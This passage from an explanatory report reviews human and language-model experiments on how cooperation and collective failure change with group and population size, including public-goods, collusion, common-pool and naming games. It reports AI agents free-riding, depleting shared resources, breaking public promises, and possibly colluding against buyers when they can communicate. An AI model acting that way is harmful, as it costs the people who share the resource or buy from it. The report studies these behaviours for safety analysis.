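| 100,000 | 55% | 44,000 | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 800,000 | 1.3 |

The exponent is about 2 while large cascades are still rare and operators have seen few or none. It falls to 1 once a large cascade is almost certain. Mistakes under permanent retaliation follow the same pattern.

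## Experiments with people in groups of different sizes

Cascade models assume how each agent reacts to others. Social scientists have measured such reactions in people since the 1970s by having them play public-goods games and Prisoner's Dilemmas in groups of 2 to 100. The theory of the one-round game predicts that nobody contributes, whatever the group size. But in most of these experiments, people start by contributing between a quarter and three quarters of their money and give less in later rounds, so group size could affect how much they give.

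### Separating group size from the return

When a group grows, either the return, r/n, falls or r has to rise, so group size never changes alone. If r is fixed, contributions could drop because the group has more members or because the return is lower. Experimenters separate these two effects by varying group size and r/n independently.

In *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, Isaac and Walker (1988) had players divide tokens between a private account and a group account in each of ten rounds. Groups had 4 or 10 members, and the marginal per-capita return, r/n, was 0.3 or 0.75. This made r equal to 3 both in groups of 4 with the high return and in groups of 10 with the low one. With r fixed at 3, contributions fell from 50% in groups of 4 to 29% in groups of 10. With r/n fixed at 0.3, they rose from 13% to 29%. Isaac and Walker concluded that larger groups do worse when growth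 lowers the per-capita return, and found no harm from group size alone.

To study groups larger than ten, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran 87 further experiments with 1,908 students, in groups of up to 100. Laboratories were too small and cash payments too expensive for most of these sessions, so students logged on over several days and earned up to three points towards their course grade. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2015), in *Cooperation in small groups*, calculated the averages below from the original data.

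| Average contribution over all rounds | n = 4 | n = 10 | n = 40 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac and Walker, r/n = 0.3 | 13% | 29% | – | – |
| Isaac and Walker, r/n = 0.75 | 50% | 46% | – | – |
| Isaac and colleagues, r/n = 0.3 | 18% | 26% | 44% | 40% |
| Isaac and colleagues, r/n = 0.75 | 43% | 44% | 39% | 38% |

At the low return, groups of 40 and 100 contributed about twice as much as groups of 4. At the high return, size made no clear difference. Size also made little difference among large groups with the same r. At r = 30, groups of 40 contributed 39% and groups of 100 contributed 40%.

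Missed rounds make the groups harder to compare. The software recorded a contribution of zero for any student who failed to log on, which in the later rounds happened up to 60% of the time in low-return groups of 4 and 35–45% of the time in groups of 100. Some of the apparent free-riding in small groups was therefore absence. But contributions also rose with group size in the 1988 sessions, where everyone was in the room, and contributions were even higher in three cash sessions with 40 people than in the course-credit version.

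### Large groups with tiny returns

Olson's argument is about groups so large that one member's contribution is barely noticeable, but with a return of 0.3, a contribution is easy to notice. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues tested returns as low as 0.02 in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* by connecting laboratories in four German cities. Their 5,160 participants played ten rounds for cash, with €1.20 to divide in each round. Groups of 8 with a return of 0.25 contributed 26.9% on average. The larger groups contributed as follows.

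| r/n | n = 20 | n = 30 | n = 40 | n = 60 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | – | – | – | 11.1% | 13.4% |
| 0.04 | – | 10.3% | 15.5% | 20.2% | 22.8% |
| 0.06 | 12.0% | 19.5% | 19.0% | 26.0% | – |
| 0.12 | – | 25.6% | 30.6% | – | – |

Along each row, where r/n is fixed, larger groups nearly always contributed more. Among cells with the same r, contributions fell between a small group and a very large one but hardly changed among groups that were already fairly large. At r = 2, they halved from 26.9% in groups of 8 to 13.4% in groups of 100. At r = 1.2, they stayed between 10% and 12% in groups of 20, 30 and 60, and at r = 3.6, groups of 30 and 60 both contributed about 26%.

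Weimann and colleagues attribute the results to how obvious it is to members that everyone gains from cooperating. They measure this by the gap between the actual return and 1/n, the return above which contributing benefits the group. The gap equals (r − 1)/n, so it shrinks as the group grows if r is fixed, and widens towards r/n if r/n is fixed. Groups of 20 with a return of 0.06 and groups of 100 with a return of 0.02 both have a gap of 0.01, and they contributed similar amounts, 12.0% and 13.4%. A curve based on the gap fitted average contributions better than group size, the return or r alone. The experiment did not directly measure what people notice, so the gap is only a stand-in for it.

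Weimann and colleagues reject the idea that large groups are unlikely to provide a public good when each member's return from a contribution is tiny. Groups of 100 with a return of 0.04 contributed almost as much as groups of 8 with a return of 0.25, but r, the return summed over the whole group, was also twice as high in the larger groups. The large groups contributed mostly in the early rounds. By the tenth, groups of 60 and 100 with returns of 0.02 or 0.04 were contributing only 3–8%, compared with 13% in the groups of 8.

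### When larger groups do worse

Most of these groups had at least four members, and cooperation may be easiest in smaller groups. Nosenzo and colleagues therefore included groups of 2 and 3 in an experiment with 364 students, who played ten rounds in fixed groups. At a return of 0.3, groups of 8 contributed 23% and groups of 4 contributed 11%, in line with the earlier results. At a return of 0.75, pairs contributed 72%, groups of 3 55%, groups of 4 65%, and groups of 8 49%.

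Contributions in the high-return groups all started between 71% and 77%. They then stayed fairly steady in pairs until the last round but declined in larger groups, fastest in the groups of 8. One explanation is that larger groups are more likely to contain a free rider, and many people cooperate only while others do. Members of small groups may also expect their own free-riding to have more influence on what the others do next.

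Both explanations need repeated play, so neither applies to a single round. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (Barcelo and Capraro, 2014) reports that in a single round played online, at a moderately high return of 0.5, participants gave 39% of their 10 cents in groups of 4 and 69% in groups of 40. An earlier experiment by Carpenter, reviewed by Nosenzo and colleagues, reshuffled the groups after every round and also found higher contributions in larger groups. At a return of 0.75, groups of 10 contributed 70% and groups of 5 contributed 50%, although there were too few independent groups to be sure of the difference.

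Barcelo and Capraro also tested a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator pays 10 cents to give the other players 30 cents to share. The total benefit is the same however large the group is, as when r is fixed. Cooperation fell from 41% in pairs to 26% in groups of 11. With about 75 people in each condition, the evidence for this drop is weaker than for the rise in the public-goods game, but the drop agrees with what Martínez-Martínez and Normann found in repeated games.

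In many real tasks, additional contributions stop helping after a certain point. In *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect*, Capraro and Barcelo (2015) had 1,195 people choose once whether to pay 10 cents to give every member of their group 5 cents. Cooperators beyond the tenth added no benefit. Across twelve group sizes from 3 to 100, cooperation rose by roughly 22 percentage points between 3 and 15 members, where it peaked, and fell by about 15 points between 15 and 100.

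The later fall in cooperation isn't necessarily a failure, because a group of 100 needs only ten cooperators for the full benefit. An eleventh would lose 10 cents without helping anyone, and if 40% cooperated, 30 people would be wasting their money. A lower rate of cooperation can therefore leave the group better off, provided at least ten people still contribute.

### Why a fixed return can favour large groups

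People may contribute partly because they care about what others receive. Suppose a member values a cent that goes to somebody else at a fraction w of a cent of their own. Writing m for the marginal per-capita return, r/n, a contribution costs the member 1 − m and gives m to each of n − 1 others. It is worthwhile if

w ≥ (1 − m)/(m(n − 1)).

At m = 0.3, the required concern for others is 0.78 in a group of 4, 0.26 in a group of 10 and 0.02 in a group of 100. At m = 0.75, it is just 0.11 in a group of 4, so most people with much concern for others would already contribute at that size. This fits the finding that group size has a strong effect when returns are low and none when they are high. If r is fixed at 3 instead, the required concern rises from 0.11 in a group of 4 to 0.26 in a group of 10, so contributions should fall, as they did in 1988.

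Isaac and colleagues derive the same expression without assuming any concern for others. In their account, a player contributes as a signal and hopes others will respond. The expression gives the fraction of the player's contribution that the others must match, on average, for the player to break even. It also equals the patience required for cooperation under permanent retaliation. The motives are hard to distinguish in these experiments because group size and return change all of them together. Neither motive explains why groups of 100 with a return of 0.75 still held back 62% of their tokens.

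### What the results imply for growth in failures

If we count each withheld contribution as a failure, we can calculate scaling exponents from the contribution rates. At r = 3, ten people in the 1988 experiment together withheld the equivalent of 7.1 people contributing nothing, compared with 2 for four people. Failures therefore grew about 3.6 times when the group grew 2.5 times, which gives an exponent of 1.4. In the German experiment at r = 2, the exponent between 8 and 100 people was only 1.07. People in the smaller groups already withheld 73% of their money, which left little room for failures to grow faster than group size.

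With r/n fixed, whether failures grow faster than group size depends on whether one counts withheld contributions or total loss. In the 1994 experiments at a return of 0.3, groups of 100 had 25 times as many people as groups of 4 and withheld about 18 times as many tokens, an exponent of 0.9. But a withheld token, worth 1 cent to its owner, cost a group of 4 a net 0.2 cents and a group of 100 a net 29 cents. The shortfall from full cooperation therefore grew from about 33 cents per round to $870 in the experiment's accounting, an exponent of 2.4.

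Members of the large groups were still far better off, gaining about $5.80 each per round from cooperation, compared with 2 cents in groups of 4. The shortfall grew because full cooperation became much more valuable, which a safety analyst would probably not call growing harm.

These exponents concern group size, n, in groups with no way to punish free riders. Xu, Cadsby and colleagues let members punish one another individually in groups of 4 and 40, and held the marginal per-capita return constant. Punishment remained effective in the groups of 40 and raised efficiency more than in the groups of 4, despite the difficulty of coordinating who punishes whom.

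The pattern at fixed r/n has held up reasonably well across studies. Zelmer's 2003 meta-analysis of 27 public-goods experiments found a moderate positive effect of group size, although the statistical evidence was weak. Weimann and colleagues report that Diederich and colleagues later found a small positive effect at a return of 0.3 in groups of 10, 40 and 100.

### Collusion among sellers

Cooperation within a group can harm people outside it. Sellers who try to keep prices high by jointly restricting output also face a social dilemma, and buyers benefit when the sellers fail to cooperate.

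In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose production is free and the price is 100 minus total output. Sellers earn the most together by producing 50 in total, which gives a price of 50. In equilibrium, where each seller chooses its best response to the others, the price is about 33 with two sellers and 20 with four. Adding sellers therefore lowers the price even if their willingness to collude stays the same, and researchers measure collusion by how far total output falls below the equilibrium level.

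Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier Cournot experiments and ran new ones with two to five firms. They found some collusion with two firms and roughly equilibrium output with three. Markets with four or five firms were never collusive and typically produced at least the equilibrium output. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, confirmed in a meta-analysis and in two experiments with 368 participants that collusion declines from two to three to four firms.

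Two firms also colluded more than four in other replications. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several, including one in which output also became more collusive as the number of firms fell from six to four. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods to test whether four firms would learn to collude if given more time. Pairs slowly learned to collude, but no four-firm market became permanently collusive.

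Adding agents can thus reduce one collective failure while increasing another, so whether failures rise or fall with the number of agents depends on which failure is counted. If the four companies with the shared database also sell competing products, buyers have less reason to fear being overcharged through collusion than they would with two companies. But if the total benefit of checking the database is fixed, each of the four has less reason to pay for checking than each of two would, and more entries may go unchecked.

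Most of these sellers couldn't talk to one another. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) found that letting price-setting firms communicate raised profits for every number of firms tested, with the largest gain in medium-sized markets. Software agents that can exchange messages may therefore collude in groups where human sellers who can't communicate would compete.

### From people to software agents

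The payoffs in these experiments apply most directly to software agents, so a test of such agents also has to separate the effect of n from the effect of r/n. The contribution rates apply much less well because they depend on how people respond to the payoffs.

People and AI agents differ most in their concern for others, w. An agent instructed only to minimise its owner's costs has a w of zero, and the advantage of large groups at a fixed return could disappear. An agent trained to be helpful might have a higher w than most people. Developers and users can change w, so the same model could free ride in one deployment and volunteer in another.

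The stakes are a related problem. The online participants played for cents, and the students played for modest sums or course credit. A software agent doesn't spend what it earns, so raising its reward in a test may change only a number in its instructions, whereas in deployment its owner bears the losses.

Boredom and forgetfulness matter less for agents, since software doesn't forget to log on, although it can crash or run out of budget. The length of the game probably matters for both people and agents. When Isaac and colleagues ran longer low-return games with groups of 10, contributions fell from 57.5% to 6.8% over 40 rounds, but only from 51% to 19% in a single 60-round game. People seem to look ahead to the end. Deployed agents often have no known last round, so the usual ten-round experiment may overstate how quickly they would stop cooperating.

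Group size affects identical copies of a model differently from people. In the German experiment, average contributions had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across groups of 8, but 3 points across groups of 100 with a return of 0.04. That is about the reduction expected if people's differences averaged out. A hundred copies of one model may share the same tendency. If so, they are less likely than a hundred people to include a lone free rider, and more likely to all free-ride together.

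## Language-model agents in n-player dilemmas

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran games with 4 to 256 language-model agents. Their results are the most direct evidence so far that larger groups do worse, although the groups they compared differ in more than size.

### Strategies written as code

With hundreds of agents, asking a model for every move would cost too much. Willis and colleagues instead had a model describe a strategy in words and then translate it into a short Python program that played the whole game. The program can respond to what the other agents do, but it can't revise its own rules. An agent's owner could also read the program before deploying it.

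Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, their makers' small, cheap models, wrote the programs. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial". The other half asked for one that served the agent itself, using words such as "selfish" or "opportunistic". Willis and colleagues call these Collective and Selfish strategies. Each model wrote 512 programs of each kind for each of three games, 9,216 in total.

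All three games last 20 rounds. In each round, an agent cooperates or defects, and it learns only how many of the others cooperated in the previous round. One is the public-goods game with r fixed at 2. In the collective-risk game, every agent receives 2 if at least half of the group contributes, and each agent that doesn't contribute keeps 1. In the common-pool game, agents harvest a stock that regrows, such as a forest, and a defector takes twice as much as a cooperator. The stock recovers fully after each round if everyone cooperates, but if everyone defects in the first round, it is gone for the remaining 19 rounds.

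Willis and colleagues compare games and group sizes using welfare efficiency, which is 0% when the group's total payoff is the lowest possible and 100% when it is the highest possible.

### Imitation among 512 users

The main experiment simulates 512 users, each of whom picks a model and an attitude, Collective or Selfish. In every generation, each user's agent plays four games in randomly drawn groups, of 4 members in one version of the experiment and 64 in the other. Each user then looks at one other user's payoff and may copy that user's model and attitude. Payoffs range from 0 to 1. The chance of copying is 50% if the two users earned the same and 52.5% if the other user earned 0.1 more. Users also occasionally switch at random.

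Willis and colleagues repeated the experiment with weaker selection, where a payoff advantage of 0.1 makes the chance of copying 50.6%, and with stronger selection, where it makes the chance 59.9%. The table gives average welfare efficiency over the last 100 of 2,000 generations.

| Selection | Public goods, n = 4 | Public goods, n = 64 | Collective risk, n = 4 | Collective risk, n = 64 | Common pool, n = 4 | Common pool, n = 64 |
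|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 71% | 19% | 67% | 26% | 83% | 24% |
| Main experiment | 65% | 4% | 57% | 23% | 91% | 15% |
| Stronger | 49% | 1% | 56% | 24% | 94% | 8% |

Groups of 64 did much worse in all three games and at all three strengths of selection. In the main experiment, the share of users with the Collective attitude was also lower in the larger groups: 11% instead of 40% in the public-goods game, 9% instead of 18% in the collective-risk game, and 19% instead of 56% in the common-pool game.

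In the public-goods game, welfare efficiency equals the share of moves that are contributions, so agents withheld contributions on 35% of moves in groups of 4 and 96% in groups of 64. In the collective-risk game, efficiency is above zero even if nobody contributes, at 14% in a group of 4 and 24% in a group of 64. The larger groups' 23% is therefore about what they would have scored if nobody had ever contributed.

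The population has 512 agents in both versions, so the experiment is evidence about group size, n, and not about population size, N. In the public-goods game, the agents together withheld about 179 contributions per round when they played in groups of 4 and about 492, almost three times as many, when they played in groups of 64.

The number of withheld contributions per group rises from 1.4 with 4 agents to 61.4 with 64. That is 44 times as many for 16 times the agents, which would be an exponent of about 1.4, but some exponent fits any two points exactly. Cooperation could have declined steadily or collapsed suddenly at 6 agents or at 60, and only results for the sizes in between could distinguish these patterns. Growth also can't continue at that rate, because 96% of contributions are already missing at 64 agents, so failures in larger groups can grow only about in proportion to group size.

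### What else changed between 4 and 64

In all three games, each agent has less reason to cooperate as the group grows. In the public-goods game, for example, the multiplier r stays at 2, so the marginal per-capita return falls from 0.5 to about 0.03.

In the collective-risk game, an agent gives up 1 unit to contribute and gains 2 if its contribution is decisive. In a single round, contributing is worthwhile only if the agent is at least 50% likely to be decisive. An agent is much less likely to be decisive in a larger group, as in the model by Santos and Pacheco.

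The common-pool game is the most natural of the three because the stock grows with the group and each agent's share of it stays the same. But the damage from a defection still spreads over more agents in a larger group. When the stock is full and everyone else cooperates, a defector gains 2 units whether the group has 4 agents or 64, but it lowers the next round's stock by 16% in the smaller group and by 0.8% in the larger one.

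The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of group size from that of the return. Isaac and Walker did separate them for people, whose contributions fell with group size at a fixed r but not at a fixed r/n. The programs give some idea of how much this confound could matter. The same programs played at both sizes, with the number of players as an input, so no model wrote a strategy specifically for 64 agents.

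The most typical of Gemini's Collective strategies keeps contributing as long as at least n/r of the others contributed in the last round. With r fixed at 2, that threshold is 2 others in a group of 4 and 32 in a group of 64. If r/n had stayed at 0.5 instead, the threshold would have been 2 at both sizes, which is much easier for a large group to meet. The most typical of Claude's Selfish strategies contributes only if at least r others did, so a fixed r/n would have raised its threshold in a group of 64 from 2 others to 32. The published results don't show which effect would be larger.

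Part of the difference probably comes from how the simulation forms groups. If half of the users choose the Collective attitude, 1 in 16 groups of 4 consists entirely of Collective agents. These groups do very well, and other users copy their members. The chance of an all-Collective group of 64 is about 1 in 18 billion billion, so nearly all large groups are mixed, and Selfish agents tend to earn more in mixed groups. Willis and colleagues think this is probably why Collective strategies survive in small groups. The effect of group size could be quite different if agents choose their partners or keep the same ones.

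### The model matters as much as the size

Willis and colleagues also tested each model separately, without imitation, in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 with every possible mix of its Collective and Selfish strategies. In the public-goods game, welfare stayed fairly high with Gemini's strategies even when all were Selfish. With Claude's and GPT's strategies, welfare collapsed once the Collective share fell to around 40%, and groups of purely Selfish GPT strategies came close to the worst possible result.

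The order changed in the common-pool game. Groups of 4 running Gemini's strategies did well with any mix, but groups of 64 reached only about 50% efficiency even when every strategy was Collective. Testing Gemini's agents only in groups of 4 would not reveal this problem. Claude's and GPT's Collective strategies kept efficiency high at all four sizes. The harm from larger groups therefore depends on which model wrote the strategies and what its user asked for.

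Imitation favours the models that exploit the others. In groups of 64, Selfish GPT strategies made up more than 65% of the population in the public-goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game. With stronger selection, these shares were 86% and 93%. The simulation leaves out users' habits, loyalties and obstacles to switching, and real users may not see how much other people's agents earn. Willis and colleagues present their results as describing where imitation leads, and do not claim to show how quickly any real population would get there.

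### Experiments with fixed incentives

*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) comes closest to a test at a fixed return. In its main experiments, 12 agents play a public-goods game in groups of 4. In some versions, each agent also privately answers two questions after every round, about what others typically contribute and what they ought to contribute. Answering these questions raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of 10, depending on the model.

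In further experiments, Muralidharan and colleagues held r/n at 0.4 and compared groups of 3, 4, 6 and 8 agents, using small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The benefit of the questions was about 0.6 tokens smaller in groups of 8 than in groups of 4, with no clear change among the smaller sizes. With groups fixed at 4, the benefit was 1.27, 1.27 and 1.32 tokens in populations of 12, 16 and 20, so population size (N) made little difference over this short range. These figures measure how much the questions helped at each size, not whether agents contributed more or less in larger groups.

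*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) measures how often agents from nine models break public promises in groups of 3 to 10. In the volunteer's dilemma, the rate stayed between 35% and 41%, with no trend. At a rate of 38%, a group of 3 breaks about 1.1 promises per game and a group of 10 breaks about 3.8, so the number of broken promises grows linearly with group size. In a game where agents decide whether to visit a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded, the rate fell by 8.6 percentage points between 3 and 10 agents, so the number of broken promises grew a little more slowly than the group.

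No study published by early December 2026 seems to report how much current models contribute at several group sizes with r/n held fixed. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) varied r between 1.1 and 2.9 in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, but only in groups of three. A study that varied both r and n would cost little by the standards of AI research and would settle whether group size or the tiny return caused the collapse at n = 64.

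### Capacity per agent

When agents compete for a limited resource, failure may depend on how much of it there is per agent. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents compete for a resource that could serve C of them at a time, with C between 1 and 6. If more than C agents tried to use it in the same round, it overloaded. The agents ran very small models, with 124 to 410 million parameters, and two of the seven ran GPT-2. The models only predicted the next number in a list of recent demand, and other code turned each prediction into a probability that the agent would try to use the resource.

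The results reversed at a ratio of capacity to agents, C/N, of about 0.5. Above about 0.6, agents that had different models and learned from experience almost never overloaded the resource. Below 0.5, they overloaded it more often than agents that tossed a biased coin. When there was room for only one agent, the most elaborate version, in which agents also formed factions, overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds. Johnson found the reversal at about the same ratio with 11 and 15 agents.

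The comparison favours the coin-tossing agents, because Johnson set their chance of trying to use the resource to C/N, its capacity divided by the number of agents, and the other agents never saw that ratio. At that setting, seven agents overload a resource with room for two in 32% of rounds. If capacity grows in proportion to the number of agents, the figure is 44% for 70 agents and 48% for 700, and it never exceeds 50%. But if capacity stays at two and 70 agents keep trying as often as the seven did, they overload the resource in practically every round. A fixed capacity therefore creates a critical number of agents, above which overload becomes the usual result, only if the agents don't adjust to it.

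Johnson's game isn't a social dilemma either, since holding back is the better choice whenever too many others try. It is difficult because the agents have to act differently from one another, which is especially hard for copies of one model. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies ten steps to collect eight balls, where a ball counted only if exactly one of them reached for it. Without randomness in their choices, the copies never finished, because they kept reaching for the same ball. Calling one the leader and the other the follower didn't help, since the labels didn't determine who should take which ball. The copies succeeded almost every time when prompted to work out a division of labour from the scene and take the part that matched their label.

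Yuan and colleagues also prove a limit on what randomness can achieve. If N copies choose independently among K targets in the same way, the chance that they all choose different ones is at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K)…(1 − (N − 1)/K).

The chance that no agents collide is 87.5% for 2 agents and 8 targets, but 39% for 8 agents and 32 targets, although both cases have four targets per agent. If every target is equally likely, the share of agents that collide rises only from 12.5% to 20%, and it never exceeds about 22% at this ratio. As teams grow, a collision somewhere therefore becomes almost certain, while the number of agents involved eventually grows in proportion to team size.

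### Draining a shared reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) kept the number of agents at four and varied how quickly a shared electricity reserve regrew. Each agent managed the electricity of a household that had surplus power by day and ran short at night. After using its own battery, each household typically still needed 2.75 kWh a night, which it could request from the reserve. The reserve regrew fastest when half full. The prompt told each agent to keep its household supplied and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity, but it did not ask the agents to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

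The four agents in each run were copies of the same model. The table shows how far the reserve was below half full, averaged over 24 rounds and ten runs.

| Demand divided by maximum regrowth | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 13.2% | 39.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0% | 0.5% | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| Grok-4.3 | 0% | 0% | 35.5% | 57.6% |

All three models preserved the reserve as long as it could replace what they needed, and depleted it as soon as it couldn't. At a ratio of 1.2, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. Nearly all of the resulting shortages came in the second half of the game and affected the same agents that had caused them.

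The agents could have avoided this by switching off some appliances or contributing more of their daytime surplus. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even self-interested households would have preserved the reserve if they had valued each round at 95% of the one before, but at 90% they would have depleted it about as badly as the models did. The models may have been impatient or may have misunderstood how the reserve regrows, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

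The study doesn't vary N, but its results suggest how a critical N could arise. A reserve that regrows by at most 11 kWh a night can supply four such households. A fifth would raise the ratio to 1.25, above the level at which all three models failed. As with Schelling's harbour, this threshold exists only if the reserve stays the same size as households join.

### Six agents and one shared target

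In the collective-risk game of Willis and colleagues, groups that missed the target always lost a benefit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the probability of loss. Six agents start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a stated probability. Reaching the target is worthwhile for the group only if that probability is above 50%. An equal split of the target is 2 units per agent per round.

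In 550 games among copies of the same model, four of the five models tested (GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) contributed close to an equal share at every risk from 10% to 100%. Human groups playing by the same rules in an earlier experiment reached the target in half of their games at a risk of 90% and in none at 10%. All the models except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when there was no risk, giving up between 18 and 37 of their 40 units for no benefit. Grok 4.20 contributed the most and kept contributing after its groups had reached the target.

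Qwen3-235B's groups reached the target in only 2% of games because its agents contributed 2 units round after round and then almost all contributed nothing in the last round. This kind of failure is typical of identical copies. Every group would have succeeded if each agent had repeated its previous move there.

A single agent that does this can make a group miss its target if the group otherwise contributes exactly what it needs. Groups of six Gemini agents always met the target, but when one Qwen agent replaced one of them, the groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude or Grok agents still met the target after the same replacement because they contributed more than necessary.

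This fragility could produce super-linear growth in larger groups. Suppose the target grows with the group and each agent skips its last-round contribution once in a thousand games, about as often as Gemini's agents did when their contribution was needed. One skipped contribution exposes everyone to the catastrophe, so the expected number of agents exposed per game is 0.04 in a group of 6 and 4 in a group of 64. Exposure therefore grows roughly with the square of group size, as it does with mistakes under permanent retaliation. A group that aims slightly above the target would avoid most of this exposure. Huynh and colleagues tested only groups of six.

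The study varied the population size in a simulation of imitation, using payoffs measured in groups that mixed two models. When the whole population was one group of six, imitation favoured Qwen. An agent that contributes less than the others in its group always earns more, even if it causes the group to fail. At a risk of 90%, groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if users had picked models at random.

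In a population of 30 that still played in groups of six, imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, and the switch to Gemini occurred at a population of only seven or eight. Agents in a larger population also compare themselves with members of other groups, so belonging to a successful group counts for more. A larger population (N) helped here, whereas a larger group size (n) did harm in the experiment by Willis and colleagues. This result is less robust than theirs, because it changes when selection is weak or when one of the competing models is missing.

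### Whether better reasoning leads to free-riding

A model that reasons more carefully might be more likely to notice that it can gain by free-riding. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) found signs of this in groups of seven agents that played a public-goods game for 15 rounds with a multiplication factor of 1.6. In each round, each agent had 20 tokens and could choose between a group with rewards and punishments and one without.

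Four conventional models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. None of their agents free-rode, defined in the study as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. Models trained to reason at length before answering contributed between 5.4 and 12.6 tokens. OpenAI's o1-mini free-rode in 69% of cases and o1-preview in 51%. But the newer o3-mini free-rode in 7% of cases at low reasoning effort, in none at medium effort and in 30% at high effort. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from one run each.

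All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and later evidence doesn't show that reasoning generally causes free-riding. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues raised the reasoning effort in their hardest condition, Gemini's average shortfall dropped from 45.5% to 10.2%. GPT's rose from 39.4% to 46.3% and Grok's hardly changed, but neither change was statistically significant. Johnson reports that Mori and colleagues found worse coordination in larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the resource-competition game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that cooperation across ten cooperation games differs between providers and between generations of models. None of these studies repeats the 2025 experiment with newer models, so it is unclear whether newer models would still free-ride in that game.

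Language models can also identify the higher-earning strategy without acting on it. In the collective-risk experiment, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly when Huynh and colleagues asked which strategy earned more at a given risk, yet they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk. Changing the prompt had more effect than changing the risk. When the prompt stated that only the agent's own payoff mattered, Claude's average contribution at zero risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3, and Gemini's from 20.0 to 1.4. At 90% risk, where the group needs the contributions, both still contributed their full share.

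## Simulated societies of language-model agents

Most of the dilemma experiments used a few dozen agents at most. Researchers vary the population size, N, over a much wider range by recording how a model responds in each situation an agent can face, then simulating thousands of agents that respond the same way. In most of these simulated societies, the agents choose words, form opinions or trade rather than play social dilemmas. Failure means that everyone agrees on the wrong thing or that a market collapses.

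### Conventions that become certain

Flint et al. used the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent has a record of only its last five encounters and no information about the rest of the population. Every encounter involves two agents, so the group size, n, stays at 2 while the population size, N, varies.

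An agent's memory in this game has 1,365 possible states. For each one, Flint et al. recorded how likely a model was to pick each word, then used these probabilities to run the simulations. Running the models directly gave closely matching results. The study covered GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B (a Qwen model) and Llama 3.1, with eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning, such as "man" and "woman". The largest populations had a million agents, according to a summary by Quadir, a communications officer at City St George's, University of London.

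Nearly all populations end up agreeing on one word. In a small population, which word wins depends largely on chance, because a word that gets ahead in the first few encounters soon fills every agent's memory. In a large population, the early chance differences average out, and the word that the model is biased towards wins. The table shows this for GPT-4o and one pair of words. Since all the agents end up using the same word, the expected number using a given word is N times its probability of winning.

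| Agents (N) | Chance that the favoured word wins | Expected agents using it | Expected agents using the other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 72.0% | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 98.1% | 98.1 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | At least 995 | 5 at most |

If the favoured word stood for a harmful convention, such as skipping a security check, the expected number of agents following it would grow slightly faster than the population between 10 and 100 agents, with an exponent of 1.13, and linearly after that. If the other word stood for the harmful convention, fewer agents would follow it in a population of 100 than in one of 10. Good and bad outcomes are both more predictable in larger populations.

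The population size above which the outcome is certain is 2 for Llama agents choosing between "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for Qwen agents choosing between "Black" and "White". These are critical sizes only in a loose sense, because the chance of that outcome rises gradually towards 100% in examples like the one in the table.

Joining small populations has a similar effect to a common cause. If 1,000 GPT-4o agents form 100 separate populations of 10, about 720 of them end up with the favoured word. If they form one population, practically all of them do. The expected number rises by less than 40%, but the failure goes from partial to total.

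Testing only a few agents can also give the wrong answer about which word will win. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tend to settle on "gay", so a test with five or fewer would have missed the reversal. This can happen because only an agent's first choice is made without memories. After that, the outcome depends on how readily the model gives up each word when a match fails.

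Flint et al. call such gaps between individual preferences and group outcomes "collective misalignment", but they don't claim that either word is harmful or contrary to human values. Their populations also consist of copies of one model, and any agent can meet any other.

### Majorities that hold themselves in place

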